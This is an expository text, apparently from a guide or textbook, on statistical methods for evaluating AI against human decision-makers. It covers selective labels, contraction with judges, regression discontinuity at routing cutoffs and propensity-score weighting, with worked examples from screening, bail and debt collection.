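An evaluator can give an AI the transcript of a human-handled chat and ask for the next message, but the customer's later messages respond to what the human wrote. Each test therefore starts from a conversation that a human has kept on track, and the results can understate the gap over a whole chat. Suppose a chat takes eight messages, all of which have to be right, and the AI gets 97% of messages right while humans get 98%. If the mistakes are independent, the AI gets about 78% of chats right and humans about 85%, a gap of 7 points instead of 1. A language model can play the customer instead, but real customers may react differently. Testing both on the same cases is safer for single replies and decisions on written claims, but whole conversations need to be randomly assigned to the AI or to humans.

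**Unused answers.** Staff who know nobody will use their answers may hurry. The service can mix unlabelled copies of emails the AI kept into the ordinary queue, as it would with a random holdout, and then hold back the replies to those copies. It should tell staff in advance that some emails will be copies, without saying which. Having staff make decisions that will be used reduces the problem but may not remove it. ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists made real assessments, but they knew another radiologist and an AI would read the same examination, which may have made them more relaxed or quicker to flag something.

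Graders who share the humans' errors can make the AI look worse than it is. Suppose staff and graders learned the same outdated refund rule, while the AI uses the current one. The graders will mark the AI wrong and the human right when the opposite is true. If this happens in 10 of the 40 cases that only the AI got right in the earlier example, the counts become 30 for the AI and 60 for the humans. The measured difference falls from −1.0 to −3.0 points, and the AI fails the 3-point test because of the grading. If the AI learned the old rule from past human replies, the graders will mark both wrong answers as right. The comparison will still be fair, but both success rates will be too high. Omar and colleagues note that errors shared by humans and a model limit every test that relies on human labels. Graders from outside the team help only if they work from an independent source, such as the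 current written policy or a record of whether the refund went through.

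## When the outcome is known only for some decisions

Even when the AI and humans judge every case, the evaluator may learn the right answer for only some of them. A clinic biopsies only the patients it recalls, and a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. Medical statisticians call their version *verification bias*. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

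D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the AI would have refused an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, the company could use repayment records to check who was right. It couldn't do this when the AI would have approved an applicant whom the officer had refused, because no loan had been made.

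### Cancers that only the AI flagged

Suppose radiologists and an AI independently read the same 1,000 scans, but the clinic follows up only the scans that the radiologists flag.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Cancers in the clinic's records | Cancers actually present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the radiologists | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the AI | 40 | No follow-up | 4 |
| Neither | 860 | No follow-up | 0 |

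In the clinic's records, the radiologists found 12 of 12 cancers and the AI found 10 of 12. The radiologists always score 100% in these records, because a cancer is recorded only if they flag it. In fact, the AI found 14 of 16 cancers (87.5%) and the radiologists found 12 of 16 (75%). The comparison depends on how many cancers were in the 40 AI-only scans, which nobody checked. If those scans had contained two cancers instead of four, the AI and the radiologists would have tied.

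The figures of 14 and 12 out of 16 are also correct only if no cancer was missed by both. If there were four more cancers among the other 860 scans, the AI would have found 14 of 20 and the radiologists 12 of 20. The gap would shrink from 12.5 points to 10, but the AI would still have found 1.17 times as many cancers. An evaluator who follows up every scan that either reader flags, as in ScreenTrustCAD, can measure this ratio without knowing how many cancers both missed. She can test the ratio against a relative margin, but she can't say what share of all cancers either reader catches.

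### Following up a random sample

If the clinic can't afford to follow up all 40 AI-only scans, it can check a random 10. Suppose one of them shows cancer. The *Begg-Greenes correction*, a standard method in medical statistics, assumes that the same proportion applies to the scans nobody checked. For each combination of readings, let N be the number of scans, v the number followed up and x the number of cancers found among those. The estimated number of cancers is

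$$x+\frac{x}{v}(N-v)=N\,\frac{x}{v}.$$

Here it is 40 × 1/10 = 4, which gives the correct result of 14 out of 16 for the AI. After doing this for every combination of readings, the analyst calculates each reader's success rate as if the clinic had followed up everybody. When the follow-up is random, this is the same as the inverse-probability weighting used for random holdouts, because each AI-only scan the clinic checks counts four times.

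However, a random sample of only ten scans has a 30% chance of including none of the four cancers, in which case the AI would again appear to have found only 10 of 12.

The correction assumes that, among cases with the same recorded results, the decision to follow up is unrelated to whether the patient has the disease. Suppose a doctor instead picks the 10 AI-only scans that look most suspicious and finds three of the four cancers. The formula then gives 12 cancers among the 40 scans, and the AI appears to have found 22 of 24 while the radiologists found only 12.

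The correction also needs some follow-up in every group. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, applied it to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Men with at least one positive result were offered a biopsy. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged his MRI scan. The formula therefore applies his result to the other 220. If his biopsy had shown cancer, it would have counted all 221 as having it. The correction barely changed the tests' estimated sensitivity, so he presumably did not have significant cancer, and the others were counted as not having it either. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random share of people who screen negative, which would remove the need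 to assume that one man's result holds for the rest.

That can require many follow-ups when missed cases are rare. If the 860 scans that nobody flagged include four missed cancers, following up a random 86 has about a 65% chance of finding none. Finding none would also be compatible with more than 25 missed cancers among the 860. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, likewise found the usual corrections inadequate when a test misses few cases. Biopsies on people with no sign of disease are also hard to justify, although an insurer could reopen a random share of rejected claims without harming anyone.

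Without any such follow-up, better records may not help. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments often fail even if the data include everything that influenced the decision. If radiologists never recall a certain kind of patient, the data contain no outcomes for such patients. One of their suggestions is to fill in missing outcomes with the experts' judgment in cases where experts consistently agree. This may be reasonable for training a model, but it is a poor way to compare one with experts. In the screening example, it could label all 40 AI-only scans as healthy, so the AI would never get credit for finding a cancer that every radiologist misses.

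### Waiting for the outcome

A cancer that nobody follows up may still cause symptoms later, so researchers can wait and count interval cancers, as in the MASAI trial. This reduces the bias but may not remove it. If two of the four AI-only cancers surface within two years, the records will contain 14 cancers, of which the AI and the radiologists each flagged 12. They will appear to tie, although the AI found two more. A longer wait would reveal more of the slow-growing cancers, but it would also add cancers that developed after the scan.

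Waiting doesn't work when the decision itself prevents the outcome. An applicant who never got a loan can't default on it, and a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detention therefore hides the outcomes that courts' risk scores are supposed to predict.

### Testing an algorithm on lenient judges' decisions

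*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. If a court assigns cases by rota, the assignment is close to random (*quasi-random assignment*), so lenient and strict judges get similar defendants. The lenient judges' records then partly show what would have happened if the strict judges had released more defendants.

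Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 110 reoffend. Contraction then works as follows:

1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, since the court knows whether each of them reoffended.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk, without using those outcomes.
3. Remove the riskiest 200, as if the algorithm had jailed them, so that 700 remain.
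4. Count how many of the 700 reoffended, say 90.
5. Compare this with the strict judge's 110.

Both now release 700 of 1,000 defendants, so the algorithm can't do better just by jailing more people. It appears to prevent 20 crimes. Nobody had to guess an outcome, because the lenient judge released all 700. However, the method can't test a release rate above 90%, because the outcomes are unknown for the people the lenient judge jailed.

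The best-known results come from New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated that ranking defendants with an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures came from simulations that also filled in outcomes for jailed defendants, so the researchers used contraction as a check because it doesn't require those outcomes. The algorithm was a statistical model trained on case records, so the result matters now mainly for its method. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that later researchers applied the same idea to immigration detention. It calls contraction a heuristic and develops a more formal version.

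A company could try contraction on refund requests if each request goes to the next free worker, some workers approve more than others, and the company learns of fraud only after paying a refund. It would first have to check that the workers get similar requests and are about equally good at judging them.

### When judges differ in skill as well as leniency

Similar caseloads are the easier condition to check, because an analyst can compare the defendants' ages, charges and criminal records across judges who sat in the same court at the same time. Large differences would show that assignment was not random. Small differences suggest that the caseloads are similar in these recorded features, but a clerk could still send difficult defendants to a particular judge for reasons that the data don't include.

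Differences in skill are a more serious problem. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, published in January 2026, gives an example of three judges deciding whether people were negligent. Each gets 1,000 people, 600 of whom were negligent. The strictest judge finds 590 liable, including 20 who were not negligent. The most lenient finds 510 liable, but 180 of them were not negligent.

The same numbers show how contraction can fail. Suppose the 600 are defendants who would reoffend if released, and the judges jail the people they find liable in the original example:

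| | Released | Would not reoffend | Reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, less skilled judge | 490 | 220 | 270 |
| Strict, more skilled judge | 410 | 380 | 30 |
| Perfect algorithm, tested by contraction | 410 | 220 | 190 |
| Perfect algorithm, choosing from all 1,000 | 410 | 400 | 10 |

To match the strict judge's release rate, the algorithm must remove 80 of the 490 people whom the lenient judge released. Even if all 80 would have reoffended, 190 reoffenders remain, compared with the strict judge's 30. A perfect algorithm looks far worse than the strict judge because it can't release any of the 180 harmless people whom the lenient judge jailed.

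A failure this large would show up in the records. If the strict judge jailed everyone the lenient judge would have jailed and some others, she could not have released more harmless people than he did, but she released 380 and he released 220. Smaller differences in skill could bias the comparison without being so easy to detect.

A skilled lenient judge can make the algorithm look better than it is. In the earlier example, he jailed 100 people, and contraction keeps them in jail whatever the algorithm would have decided. Some may have made threats in the courtroom that the algorithm has no record of. Suppose that, working alone, it would release 40 of these 100 in place of 40 from its 700. If 30 of the 40 it newly releases reoffend, and 8 of the 40 they replace did, the algorithm's total rises from 90 crimes to 112. That is slightly worse than the strict judge's total, whereas under contraction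 the algorithm appeared to prevent 20 crimes. Contraction tests the algorithm after a lenient human has jailed the most obviously dangerous people. A court might use the algorithm that way, but a fully automated service would have no human to screen cases first.

### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) shows that an AI's own predictions can be badly misleading when they replace missing outcomes. The study covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested patients for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of these visits. The researchers trained a model to predict the test results from information available when the patient arrived.

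Unnecessary tests were fairly easy to find because the results were known for patients whom doctors tested. The researchers estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for worthwhile treatment.

Finding patients whom doctors *should* have tested was harder. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would find 2,738 more blockages, whereas doctors' tests had found only 266 in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as how a patient looked and the results of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers gave the model ECG data for the patients who had it, its predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them. An evaluator who had filled in the missing results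 with the original model's predictions would have blamed doctors for many errors they didn't make.

The researchers instead looked at what happened to untested patients. Among those the model ranked riskiest, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk is 2%. Doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. But a doctor who suspects a heart attack would normally at least order an ECG, and high-risk patients who had neither the definitive test nor an ECG still had a 4.3% rate of serious events. This is good evidence that doctors overlooked some of them.

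For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a comparison similar to the one between judges. Patients met different triage teams depending on when they arrived, and some shifts had more testing than others. The patients' recorded characteristics differed very little between shifts. In the highest-risk group, the one-year death rate was about 2.6 percentage points lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least.

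The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to explain by testing alone. In one example, the testing rate for high-risk patients was 19.9% on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. If the shifts compared for deaths differed in testing by a similar amount, about five in six extra tests would have had to prevent a death. In a second model, testing rates differed more between shifts, which would mean fewer deaths prevented per extra test. Chance or other differences in care may account for part of the effect, although the researchers found no similar benefit for low-risk patients.

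The study shows that doctors make predictable mistakes in both directions, but not that the model would do as well as doctors if it chose all the tests itself. The large effect of the ECG data is a reason to doubt that it would.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare a judge with an algorithm without letting the algorithm decide any cases. Their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covered 1,891 arrests. In a random half of cases, the judge saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. In every case, the judge either released the person without a deposit or required cash bail. A decision counted as correct if it matched how the person would behave if released without a deposit.

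Nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have behaved well without it, but random assignment lets researchers measure how the score changes this number. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 630 who behave well and 120 who offend. With the score, she releases 625 who behave well and 115 who offend. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well, so five fewer correct releases mean five more people needlessly given cash bail. The score prevents five bad releases but causes five needless bail decisions, so the total number of errors stays the same. In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement from showing the judge the score.

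The score alone is harder to evaluate, because the judge made every decision. In the 943 cases where she didn't see the score, she released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and their behaviour is known. She required cash bail from another 89 for whom it recommended release, so it isn't known how they would have behaved if released without bail.

Even so, the missing outcomes sometimes can't change the answer. If all 89 would have behaved well, which is the best case for the score, it would still make more errors than the judge unless at least 53 of the 195 people she released committed a violent crime. Only 5% of everyone in the study did. The rate among the 195 was probably higher, since the score had marked them as risky, but it would have to exceed 27% for the score to make fewer errors than the judge. In their full analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the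 score alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting violent crime. A large language model did worse than the judge too, but that result is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

This conclusion depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose 20 of the 195 people committed a violent crime. The score would have required cash bail from all 195, including the 175 who did not. If a violent crime is more than about four times as bad as a needless bail decision, the data no longer rule out that the score would do better than the judge. The answer then depends on the missing outcomes for the 89 people, which a larger trial of the same kind would not reveal.

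*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar limit for algorithms in general. If the human decides partly on information missing from the records, the paper derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of weighing errors. To get a single answer, it assumes ignorability and overlap, here for which cases have a recorded outcome rather than for who handles them.

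## Comparing cases just above and below a routing threshold

When a strict cutoff on a score decides who handles each case, an analyst can compare the cases just above and just below it. Suppose a chatbot keeps every request with a difficulty score below 70 and staff get the rest. A request that scores 69.9 is almost the same as one that scores 70.1, but the chatbot answers the first and a person answers the second. A sudden change in the success rate at 70 therefore measures the difference between the AI and the staff on requests of that difficulty. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*. An analyst can use it without running an experiment, as long as the records include the score.

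### The jump at the cutoff

Write S for the score and c for the cutoff, with the AI handling every case below c. The effect at the cutoff is

$$\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]=E[Y(\text{AI})-Y(\text{human})\mid S=c].$$

The first term is the success rate that the AI's cases approach as their scores rise towards the cutoff, and the second is the rate that the humans' cases approach as their scores fall towards it. The equation holds if neither handler's average potential outcome jumps at c, an assumption called *continuity*. The humans' success rate on cases just above 70 is then also the rate they would have reached on cases just below it.

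Suppose 10,000 requests are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 100. At a score of s, the AI would succeed on (99 − 0.2s)% of requests and humans on (99 − 0.1s)%.

| Comparison | AI | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on the cases they handled | 92.0% | 90.5% | +1.5 points |
| Requests at the cutoff | 85.0% | 92.0% | −7.0 points |
| The 7,000 AI-kept requests | 92.0% | 95.5% | −3.5 points |

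The AI looks better than humans in the raw totals, but the jump at the cutoff shows that it does worse than they do there. The records don't contain the data for the last row, because no human handled a request that scored below 70.

Few requests score almost exactly 70, so the analyst must use a wider range. Averaging all requests within 20 points of the cutoff would give 87% for the AI and 91% for humans. That gap of 4 percentage points is too small because the AI's requests in that range are easier. Analysts usually fit a line to the results on each side and compare the two lines at 70, which gives the correct gap of 7 percentage points.

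Fitting lines takes about four times as many cases as comparing averages to reach the same precision. With only the 500 requests on each side within 5 points of the cutoff, the expected 95% interval would run from about −15 to +1. Widening the range to 20 points would narrow the interval to about −11 to −3, but if success rates follow a curve over that range, a straight line will misestimate the jump at the cutoff.

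### What can go wrong at the cutoff

Continuity concerns results that never happened, so nobody can test it directly. *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) describes two indirect checks, which rely on the somewhat stronger assumption that nobody can control scores precisely. If that assumption holds, neither the recorded features of the cases nor the number of cases should jump at the cutoff.

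Staff who can edit the difficulty score might raise pleasant requests from 68 to 71 so they can answer them themselves. This would leave too few requests just below 70 and too many just above. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends comparing the counts on each side of the threshold, using ranges of several widths. But *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) points out that a smooth count is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. If staff also lowered an equal number of unpleasant requests from 71 to 68, the counts would match, but the AI would get more of the unpleasant requests.

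Another rule may apply at the same cutoff. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses the example of the legal drinking age. If deaths jump at 21 for some other reason, the jump doesn't measure the effect of legal drinking. In a chat service, requests above 70 might also go to the front of the queue, and the jump would then include the benefit of a shorter wait.

The comparison can be biased if scores change while someone is working on a case. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses hospital software that sends an alert when a patient's risk score crosses a threshold. Analysts may use each patient's highest score because it shows whether an alert was ever sent, but an alert can change the patient's treatment and therefore the later scores. Similarly, a chatbot's bad answer can push a customer's frustration score over the escalation threshold,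 so the chats just above it would include some that the AI had made worse. The design works best when a single score, calculated before anyone starts on the case, decides who handles it.

### Using the deferral score

Palomba and colleagues apply this design to AI systems that defer some cases to humans, with the operator's threshold on the reject score as the cutoff. They note that developers who can run the model on the deferred cases have both the model's and the humans' answers, so they don't need the cutoff, while an auditor who can't get the model's answers can estimate the difference only at the cutoff. The same limit applies to someone evaluating the cases the AI kept, because they lack the human answers.

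Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems on one synthetic dataset and four real ones, which contained natural images, galaxy photographs, hate speech and chest X-rays. They set the cutoff so that the model kept between 10% and 90% of cases.

On the synthetic data, humans were 35.6 points less accurate than the model at the cutoff when the best system's model kept 20% of cases, but 48.5 points more accurate when it kept 60%. The system was most accurate overall when the model kept between 40% and 50% of cases, where humans and the model were about equally accurate at the cutoff. An operator can therefore use the jump to decide which way to move the cutoff. If humans are more accurate there, sending them slightly more cases will raise overall accuracy.

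On the real datasets, most of the jumps were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest that the test sets were too small, or that humans and the model were about equally accurate near the cutoff. They also ran 665 tests across their two situations and corrected for the number of tests by requiring a p-value below about 0.00008, which makes a real difference easy to miss. One significant jump was in the hate speech data, where humans were 34.8 points more accurate at the cutoff when one system's model kept 90% of cases.

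The results were much clearer when both the human's and the model's answers were available. When the best system's model kept 90% of the hate speech cases, humans were 29.5 points more accurate than the model on the cases it handed over. On the X-rays, handing cases to humans improved accuracy by up to 26.2 points for male patients, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that the system benefits men but not women. That conclusion would require evidence that the gain for women is negligible, or at least a test of the difference between the two groups.

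### Debts of 300 yuan

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a cutoff at a large Chinese online lender, which phones borrowers who miss a monthly payment. Borrowers who are late for the first time always get human callers. If they are late again, debts with at most 300 yuan (about $42) of principal remaining go to an AI caller and almost always stay with it. Larger debts go to humans by the sixth day overdue.

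The AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from scripts, in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. The study covers debts that became overdue in 2021 and 2022, so it is weak evidence about today's voice agents. The outcome is the money collected so far, discounted at 24% a year, as a percentage of the overdue amount. The table gives the results at the cutoff, based on about a million debts between 100 and 500 yuan.

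| Days overdue | AI's side | Humans' side | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | −3.8 (−4.4 to −2.8) |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | −5.0 (−5.9 to −3.5) |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | −7.8 (−8.7 to −6.4) |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | −9.2 (−9.9 to −8.0) |
| 90 | 80.0% | 86.4% | −6.5 (−7.1 to −5.6) |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | −4.6 (−5.2 to −3.8) |

The gap peaked at about 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. With a 3-point margin, the AI would clearly fail at both times. The gap narrowed because the AI kept calling almost twice a day for a year, while humans called less and less. Among borrowers with high credit scores, the gap eventually shrank to about 2 points, perhaps because many of them only needed a reminder.

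Human callers also cost more than AI. When Choi and colleagues subtracted the callers' pay, the gap between humans and AI was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. A call about a small debt costs nearly as much as one about a large debt, so on small debts, the net benefit of using humans is smaller than their collection figures suggest.

The company never told borrowers about the 300-yuan cutoff, so they had no reason to aim for either side of it. Even so, within half a yuan of the cutoff, 2,042 debts were on the AI's side and 1,317 on the humans'. People like to borrow and repay round sums, and debts also clustered at 200 and 400 yuan, where the routing didn't change. Within 5 yuan of the cutoff, the counts were almost equal (12,480 and 12,569). When Choi and colleagues dropped every debt within 2 yuan of the cutoff, the one-month gap was 9.4 points instead of 9.2.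 They also found no jump in borrowers' recorded characteristics at 300 yuan, and no jump in repayments at 200 or 400.

These checks are good evidence that the routing rule caused the gap, but the rule changed more than whether a human or an AI made the calls. During the first 25 days, humans called borrowers two to four times as often as the AI did. By day 10, about 17% of calls on the humans' side went to the borrower's "emergency contacts", such as parents or colleagues, compared with 1.5% on the AI's side. The study therefore compares two ways of collecting debts. An AI that called borrowers or their emergency contacts as often as the humans did might have collected more.

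The early gaps are also hard to interpret, because the AI made the first calls on some of the debts just above the cutoff. When a cutoff changes only the *share* of cases that the AI handles, analysts use a "fuzzy" version of the design:

$$\text{effect of the AI}=\frac{\text{jump in the outcome}}{\text{jump in the share handled by the AI}}.$$

Choi and colleagues say in one passage that the AI at first handled about 80% of cases just above the cutoff, and in another that it handled 20%. If it handled 80%, its share changed by only 20 points at the cutoff, so the 3.8-point gap on day 2 implies an effect of 19 points. If it handled 20%, its share changed by 80 points, and the implied effect is less than 5 points. Humans handled all the larger debts from day 6, so this uncertainty matters less for the later results.

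### Four days of AI calls on larger debts

The same company also ran a randomised experiment. Each month it took a random 10% of larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. It gave half of these to humans from day 2. The other half went to the AI from day 2 to day 5 and to humans from day 6. The sample contained 147,424 debts, with an average remaining principal of about 8,600 yuan.

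| Days overdue | AI first, then humans | Humans only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | −8.8 points |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | −12.1 points |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | −2.3 points |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | −0.8 points |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | −0.7 points |

Whether starting with the AI is "no worse" depends on when the company measures. With a 3-point margin, it badly fails the non-inferiority test on day 5. After a year, the interval runs from about −1.0 to −0.4, so it passes even though it is still slightly worse.

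However, the money collected on the original debt doesn't measure all of the harm. Of the borrowers the AI called first, 62.7% also missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of those who spoke only to humans. A year later, the AI group was still 1.3 percentage points more likely to miss a payment.

Choi and colleagues suggest that being called by an AI is uniquely damaging. When humans made the first call on a weekend, they collected 1.5 points less that day than on weekdays, but this loss disappeared within a few days. But even these weekend calls worked much better than the AI's, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting harm.

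The AI was worse at getting promises to pay. In the first call they answered on day 2, 44% of the AI's borrowers promised to pay, compared with 65% of the humans' borrowers. Among those who promised, 34% of the AI's borrowers and 54% of the humans' paid the same day. The AI counted only promises to pay that day, while humans also counted promises to pay the next day, but this can't explain why a smaller share of the AI's promises led to same-day payment. The AI also waited longer between calls, which Choi and colleagues estimate explains about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on day 2.

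### Why the two designs give different answers

On day 5, the gap was 5 points at the cutoff and 12 points in the experiment. By day 30, it was 9 points at the cutoff and less than 1 point in the experiment. Both sets of results can be correct because they measure different things.

The cutoff design measures the effect of leaving a debt of about 300 yuan with the AI more or less permanently, while the experiment measures the effect of four days of AI calls on debts that were typically far larger. In the first few days, the experiment's comparison group got calls only from humans, whereas some debts just above the cutoff were also getting AI calls. After day 5, humans took over the AI's debts in the experiment but not those below the cutoff. A company deciding whether to let an AI keep small debts needs the cutoff result, and one deciding whether an AI should make the first few calls on larger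 debts needs the experimental result.

The company also upgraded its AI several times and randomly assigned cases among the versions in use. Over the first five days, the fourth version collected 3.0 points more than the first. Once humans took over, this lead shrank to 1.2 points on day 6 and disappeared by day 10. Choi and colleagues write in their introduction that humans collected 3 points less on day 6 after the upgrade, but their detailed results show a drop of 1.9 points on day 6 and about 3 points by day 10.

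The better AI had already collected the easier debts, leaving the harder ones for humans. A manager who looked only at the human callers' results on day 6 might have thought the callers were getting worse. Their success rate on escalated cases is therefore not a stable human baseline, even when the same people do the same work.

### When AI collectors did better

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, by Fang, Chang and colleagues, reports two randomised experiments with a loan collection firm. An AI collected 49% to 94% more than humans when it was instructed to show positive emotions to borrowers who were slightly late and negative emotions to those who were repeatedly late. When its instructions didn't suit the borrower, it did worse than humans because it followed them rigidly.

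The AI in these experiments didn't tell borrowers it was an AI, whereas borrowers at Choi and colleagues' lender could easily hear that they were talking to a machine. This difference may be important, because Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on selling loan renewals in which an AI's success rate fell by 80% when it began by disclosing that it was an AI. A firm that tells borrowers its callers are AI therefore can't assume it will get Fang and colleagues' favourable result.

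Together, the studies don't show that AI is generally better or worse than humans at collecting debts. They tested different systems with different instructions, and in Fang and colleagues' experiments, changing only the emotional instructions reversed the result.

### Cases far from the cutoff

The debt-collection result at 300 yuan doesn't show how the AI does on debts of 30 yuan. In the earlier example with difficulty scores, the AI is 7 points worse than humans at the cutoff but only 1 point worse on requests that score 10. The records show only the first of these gaps. If humans would instead have succeeded on 92% of requests at every score below 70, the gap at the cutoff would still be 7 points, but the AI would be exactly as good as humans on average across the requests it kept.

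The result at the cutoff can sometimes serve as a worst case. If the AI's shortfall only gets smaller as requests get easier, an AI that passes a non-inferiority test at the cutoff would also pass on the rest of its cases. That assumption is plausible when the routing score accurately predicts where humans have an advantage, but less so when the score measures something else, such as the size of a debt.

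Moving the cutoff provides more evidence. If the chat service lowers it from 70 to 60 in March, staff will start handling requests that score between 60 and 70, and the analyst can compare their results with the AI's February results on those requests. But the service may have changed in other ways between the two months. The lower cutoff would also give staff a third more work, which could make them less careful.

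Randomising the cutoff removes the need to compare different months. Suppose the service draws a cutoff of 50, 60 or 70 for each request, with equal probability. Requests that score between 50 and 60 then have a one-in-three chance of going to a human, and those between 60 and 70 a two-in-three chance. The expected gaps are −5.5 and −6.5 points, which suggests that the AI's shortfall shrinks as requests get easier. Randomising sends about 1,000 more requests out of 10,000 to humans.

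The service has no human results for requests below 50, which make up 5,000 of the 7,000 that the AI originally kept. Continuing the trend would put the average gap there at about −2.5 points, but the trend may not hold there. To check, the service could occasionally draw a cutoff of zero, which sends a request to a human whatever its score. Doing this for one request in 20 would give it a 5% random holdout among the easiest requests and more human results close to the original cutoff, where the AI is most likely to fall short.

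## Adjusting for recorded differences between cases: the German mammography study

When people choose the handler case by case, an analyst can still adjust for the differences between cases, provided the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice and the result. A German study of nearly half a million women shows how much this adjustment can change the answer.

### Stratification and propensity scores

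The simplest method is *stratification*. The analyst sorts cases into groups with the same recorded features, subtracts the humans' success rate from the AI's within each group, and averages the differences. Each group k gets the weight it has among the AI-kept cases:

$$\hat D_{kept}=\sum_k\frac{n_{A,k}}{n_A}\,(\hat p_{AI,k}-\hat p_{H,k}).$$

For the example service, with its easy and hard cases, this again gives −3.5 points. But ten yes-or-no features would make 1,024 groups, and many of those would contain AI cases but no human cases.

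A *propensity score* replaces all the features with one number, the probability, given a case's recorded features, that the AI handles it. Call it g. Among cases with the same g, the AI's cases and the humans' cases have the same mix of recorded features on average, so the analyst only has to make the groups alike in g. She does this in three steps:

1. Estimate g for every case, usually with a logistic regression that predicts the handler from the features.
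2. Count each human-handled case g/(1 − g) times, so that the humans' cases resemble the AI's.
3. Check that the recorded features now match in the two groups.

In the example, g is 0.875 for easy cases and 0.1 for hard ones. Weighting each of the humans' easy cases by 7 and each of their hard cases by 1/9 turns their 1,000 easy and 1,800 hard cases into 7,000 and 200. Their weighted success rate is then 94.3%, which is the correct figure. A random holdout uses the same kind of weighting, but with known probabilities.

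### Overlap weights

As with a very small random holdout, this weighting is unstable when humans rarely get some kind of case. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, proposed weighting each case by its probability of going to the *other* handler:

$$\hat D_{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}(1-g_i)Y_i}{\sum_{i\in A}(1-g_i)}-\frac{\sum_{i\in H}g_iY_i}{\sum_{i\in H}g_i}.$$

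No case can count more than once. Li and colleagues show that, in large samples, these *overlap weights* give the smallest variance of any in a broad class of weights that make the two groups comparable.

The drawback is that these weights change which cases the comparison describes. In the example, the AI's 7,000 easy cases count as 875 and its 200 hard ones as 180, and the humans' cases come to the same totals. The estimated difference is −5.9 points instead of −3.5, because hard cases now make up 17% of the total instead of 3%. Both figures are correct, but −5.9 describes cases that could plausibly have gone to either the AI or a human, while −3.5 describes the cases the AI actually keeps. With a 5-point margin, the AI is acceptable if the difference is −3.5 but not if it is −5.9.

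### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust method that Choe and colleagues applied to abstaining models also works here. To estimate how humans would have done on the AI-kept cases, the analyst:

1. fits a model m that predicts human success from a case's features, using the cases humans handled;
2. averages its predictions over the AI-kept cases;
3. adds the model's weighted errors on the human-handled cases.

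$$\hat p_H=\frac{1}{n_A}\left[\sum_{i\in A}m(x_i)+\sum_{i\in H}\frac{g_i}{1-g_i}\,\bigl(Y_i-m(x_i)\bigr)\right]$$

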